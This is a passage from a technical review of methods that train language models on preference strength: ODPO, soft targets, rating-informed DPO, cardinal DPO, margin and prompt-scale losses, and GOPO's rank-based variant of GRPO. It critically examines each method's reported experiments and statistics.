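In their first experiments, Amini and colleagues used classifiers to measure preference strength. They trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews and a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text, then compared how well DPO and ODPO did for the same amount of drift from the starting model. ODPO usually did better, especially with little data. With 8,000 or 9,000 toxicity pairs, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half, while DPO barely reduced it.

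In these tests the offset was the logarithm of the difference in scores, which is negative for differences below 1. For two reviews that are 0.1 apart, the offset is −2.3, and the initial push on the gap is 0.09 instead of DPO's 0.50. ODPO therefore worked largely by giving less weight to weak pairs, a gradual version of Meta's filter for Llama 3. This can't fully explain ODPO's advantage over DPO, because offsets equal to the raw difference, which are never negative, also beat DPO on film reviews. However, the raw offsets caused more drift. Models trained with them reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 1, while models trained with the logarithmic offset reached the same reward at 0.4.

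The third test used human ratings of Reddit post summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Amini and colleagues set the offset to the logarithm of the difference between two summaries' ratings. A one-point difference gives an offset of zero, so those pairs had the same loss as in plain DPO. GPT-4 compared ODPO's summaries with DPO's on 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's output is. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. The standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result is more than two standard errors from 50%.

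Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models with soft targets on two datasets and tested them on MT-bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10. When preference strengths came from GPT-4's ratings, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.53, against 7.40 with DPO, and the 2-billion-parameter model scored 6.10, against 6.09. The gains were larger with Reddit data, where strengths came from readers' net votes. The larger model scored 7.23 with soft targets and 6.49 with plain DPO, which was below its score of 6.84 before training.

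Net votes are a noisy measure of preference strength because they depend on how many people saw an answer and how many of them agreed about it. The method helped most on this data, which suggests that it limits the damage from unreliable labels. When a pair is mislabeled, plain DPO can keep widening the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, while a soft target limits how far that gap grows. Training with the same soft target for every pair would show how much of the gain depends on recording preference strength.

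### Combining ratings with choices

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains when recording preference strength should speed up learning. For methods that use only choices, the known error bounds grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards. With accurate ratings, they grow only polynomially. The reason is again that choice rates level off near 100% as the reward difference between two answers grows.

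They propose three losses. One subtracts the rating difference as an offset, multiplied by a constant for how far the developer trusts the ratings. Another does the same but replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. The third, a combined loss, adds the regression loss to plain DPO:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\frac{(\Delta-m)^2}{2V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the errors in the ratings. Since the two terms are separate, a pair without a rating can still contribute to the first.

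Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GPT-4's ratings and tested each on two benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The offset method with the logistic loss did best in three of the six tests, and the combined loss did best in two. Another method that used both ratings and choices did best in the sixth. Methods that used only choices did worse, as did regression on the ratings alone, which has the same loss as cardinal DPO. This study is the closest thing to an independent test of that loss, and its results suggest keeping the binary term.

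They also corrupted the ratings by swapping the two answers' scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. With a trust constant of 4, performance fell quickly as the share of swaps rose, but with a constant of 1 it hardly changed. Their theorem guarantees that, with the right constant, the error bound is of no higher order than DPO's, however bad the ratings are. Developers still have to find that constant, which depends on an error rate nobody knows in advance.

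In another test, the combined loss beat DPO even when only half of the pairs had ratings. So a developer could ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer for a sample of pairs and collect binary labels for the rest. But the ratings in all these tests came from an AI model, which is probably more consistent than a pool of human raters.

### Cardinal DPO on models that differ on three prompts

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments with cardinal DPO. The first tested whether the method picks the model that a person prefers overall, which is the question in their impossibility theorem. They built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could judge each model as a whole. Raters also gave a binary label and a price for each prompt. Training could adjust only one number, θ, which was the probability of using the first model's answers instead of the second's and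 started at one half.

Because training adjusts only one number, the gap on every prompt has the same size, $\lambda\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$, and its sign depends on which model's answer the rater preferred. Plain DPO therefore favours the model that wins two or three of the prompts, and cardinal DPO favours the one with the higher total of prices.

| | Cases | Cardinal DPO correct | Plain DPO correct |
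|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 401 | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Methods picked different models | 48 | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the second row add up to more than 100 because Whitfill and Slocum counted either pick as correct when the rater was indifferent. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of the 48 cases and the other method in 16, so at least 12 must have been ties. Excluding 12 ties, cardinal DPO wins by 32 to 4. The methods agreed in the other 353 cases, and both were right in 90% of them.

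When a large price on one prompt outweighed small prices on two others, the raters' overall verdict usually followed the large price, which is good evidence that the prices reflected how strongly they preferred an answer. Some of this agreement may come from raters keeping their overall verdict consistent with prices they had already given. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several ways of arranging the labelling and expanded the one that looked promising, which could have inflated the result. The experiment cannot show how often such conflicts arise between real models, which differ on far more than three prompts.

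### Cardinal DPO with simulated rewards

In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a real language model on simulated preferences. They fine-tuned a reward model on their priced data and used it to score pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between the scores, and plain DPO received only its sign. Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained for one pass over the data.

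The reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. With the starting model's average set to zero, cardinal DPO's average reward was 50% higher than plain DPO's. Cardinal DPO also had a higher average reward after 2,000 training steps than plain DPO had after more than 14,000. On held-out pairs, the two methods ranked answers about equally well when the true gap between the two answers was small, but cardinal DPO did better when the gap was medium or large.

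These labels were much better than any person could give. They had no noise and came from the same reward model that later scored the results, so cardinal DPO trained on exact differences in the score used to compare the methods. The lack of noise also hurt plain DPO, because binary labels reveal the strength of preferences through raters' mistakes, and these simulated raters made none. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. Supporting that conclusion would require a test with realistic errors in the prices, and 2,000 steps is a seventh of 14,000, not a tenth.

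### Cardinal DPO with real prices

The third experiment repeated the training with the five raters' real prices. Most measures below are the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model's score gap had the right sign. For some measures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important the difference between the answers was and whether it was mainly in substance or style.

| Measure | Plain DPO | Cardinal DPO |
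|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, according to Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results fit the theory. Cardinal DPO got about as many pairs right, but more of them were pairs with higher prices, and it lost accuracy on style in exchange. Both methods scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning, as one would expect if the prices changed only the model's priorities.

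However, the accuracies are so low that the pattern may not mean much. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so neither model had learned to predict the raters' choices. On pairs that differ in substance, both did worse than guessing. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so that subset may have had as few as nine pairs. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the two win rates correspond to roughly 19 and 30 wins, a difference that could be due to chance. Whitfill and Slocum tested statistical significance only in the first experiment.

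Their check with other values of λ makes the results look less stable:

| λ | Plain DPO, correct pairs | Cardinal DPO, correct pairs | Plain DPO, weighted by price | Cardinal DPO, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Cardinal DPO was at least as good in every row, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign of robustness. But getting only 34% of pairs right is well below chance, which suggests either a very small test set or a training problem. At λ = 0.01, cardinal DPO did far better than in the main experiment, and about as well as one could hope when raters agree about 67% of the time. Changing λ affected the scores much more than changing the labels did.

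Cardinal DPO differs from plain DPO in both its labels and its loss, which is squared instead of logistic. IPO, an existing method, also uses a squared loss, but with the same target for every pair, $(\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$, and needs only binary labels. Training IPO on the same pairs would show how much of any gain comes from the prices.

### Margins, prompt scales and answer length

Khorasani and colleagues tested strength labels from a larger group of raters in September 2026, using NVIDIA's HelpSteer data. Their method makes three changes to DPO. It subtracts a margin $m$ of 1, 2 or 3 for the three strength categories, divides by a scale $q(x)$ that depends on the prompt, and divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. Without the last change, the loss is

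$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{q(x)}\right).$$

A larger $q(x)$ makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap meets the margin. To estimate $q(x)$, the researchers split the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary models with margins, leaving out a different group each time. They then measured how far each model's gaps fell short of or exceeded the margins on the prompts it had not seen. A small network learned to predict a scale between ½ and 2 from features of the prompt. Unless length is accounted for, this scale could partly measure variation in length, because a longer answer adds up log-probability ratios over more tokens.

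The table shows how often each trained model beat plain DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, counting a tie as half a win. The last column gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a different set of prompts.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 8B on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| MMPO | 49.1% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| ODPO, offset of 0.75$m$ | 51.4% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
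| Margin $m$ | 50.6% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Margin and prompt scale | 55.9% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Margin and length normalization | – | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| All three changes | 61.5% | 65.3% | 21.6% |
| SimPO (length normalization, no strength labels) | 51.2% | 58.9% | 15.3% |

The win rates on HelpSteer3 have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. For the larger model, the strength margin alone accounts for 4.8 of the full method's 15.3-point gain. Adding only the prompt scale brings another 1.1 points, and adding only length normalization brings 1.8, but adding both brings 10.6. Most of the improvement therefore depends on combining two changes that are not strength labels. SimPO, which doesn't use strength, beat every method that used only strength.

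MMPO did badly, but this was hardly a fair test of soft targets. The setting that Khorasani and colleagues selected gave targets of 90%, 98.8% and 99.9% for the three preference strengths, which are nearly binary labels.

Results on HelpSteer2 were similar, although the test had only 224 prompts and a margin of error of more than 6 points. The 1-billion-parameter model won 52.2% of comparisons with a margin alone, 49.3% with ODPO and 51.6% with MMPO. Adding the prompt scale to the margin raised the win rate from 52.2% to 60.3%, and using all three changes raised it to 64.7%. SimPO reached 63.0% without strength labels.

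The full method may still need the strength labels, since it fits the prompt scale to the margins. A control with a prompt scale and length normalization but a margin of zero would settle this, but Khorasani and colleagues did not run one. They varied the margin on HelpSteer2 only for the version without length normalization. Halving the margin lowered the win rate from 60.3% to 54.5%, and raising the margin by half lowered the win rate to 54.2%, but both changes are within the margin of error.

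Khorasani and colleagues judged answers to the HelpSteer prompts with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, that they had also used to choose the settings, so some of the gains may be specific to that model's scoring. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the full method still came first, but the margin alone scored slightly below plain DPO. Each result in the table comes from a single training run. The full method also needed five auxiliary models, so it used several times as much computation as DPO.

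Win rates also can't show whether strength labels lead to better priorities between prompts, because they count every prompt equally. Whitfill and Slocum's price-weighted accuracy was at least an attempt to measure this.

### Training on ranks alone

In *GOPO* (February 2026), Choi, Saha and colleagues take the opposite approach and discard the sizes of rewards. They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is good at identifying which of two answers is better, but that its score gaps are noisy and poorly calibrated, so the language model should learn only from the order of the answers.

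GOPO modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. GOPO instead gives the best answer an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them.

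Suppose three answers about a drug dose are all safe and score 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, while a dangerous one scores −5.0:

| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 4.9 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 4.8 | 0.55 | −0.67 |
| −5.0 | −1.73 | −2.00 |

GRPO mostly teaches the model to avoid the dangerous answer. GOPO does this too, but also teaches the model to prefer one safe answer to another that is almost as good. That is useful if the reward model orders the safe answers correctly, and harmful if the differences of 0.1 are noise.

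Choi and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight answers per prompt and GPT-5 as the judge. After the same number of training steps, the largest model trained with GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, and its answers at that point were about as good as the fully trained GRPO model's.

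Some of this speed may come from GOPO's larger advantages rather than its use of ranks. With eight answers, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, so rewards count for more under GOPO relative to the penalty on drift. Choi and colleagues link the larger updates to faster drift and faster convergence. Training GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would make the two equal in size and test whether ranks still help.

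GOPO's results are compatible with the case for graded labels, because they concern a later step. Its reward models learned from comparisons, and Whitfill and Slocum would agree that score gaps learned that way are unreliable. The experiments do not test gaps learned from prices, but one could do so by training a reward model on prices and running both methods with it. If the prices made the gaps more accurate, the advantage of using ranks should shrink or reverse.

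GRPO is also a problem for a developer who wants preference strength to set priorities between prompts. It divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives every prompt the same overall weight, whether its answers differ by 0.1 points or by 10. Birthday poems then influence training as much as drug doses do, even if the reward model has learned that the doses matter more. GRPO still keeps the uneven spacing of answers to the same prompt, which GOPO removes. To benefit from graded labels in this step, a developer would have to subtract the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation, or use a loss such as cardinal DPO that keeps the size of each preference.
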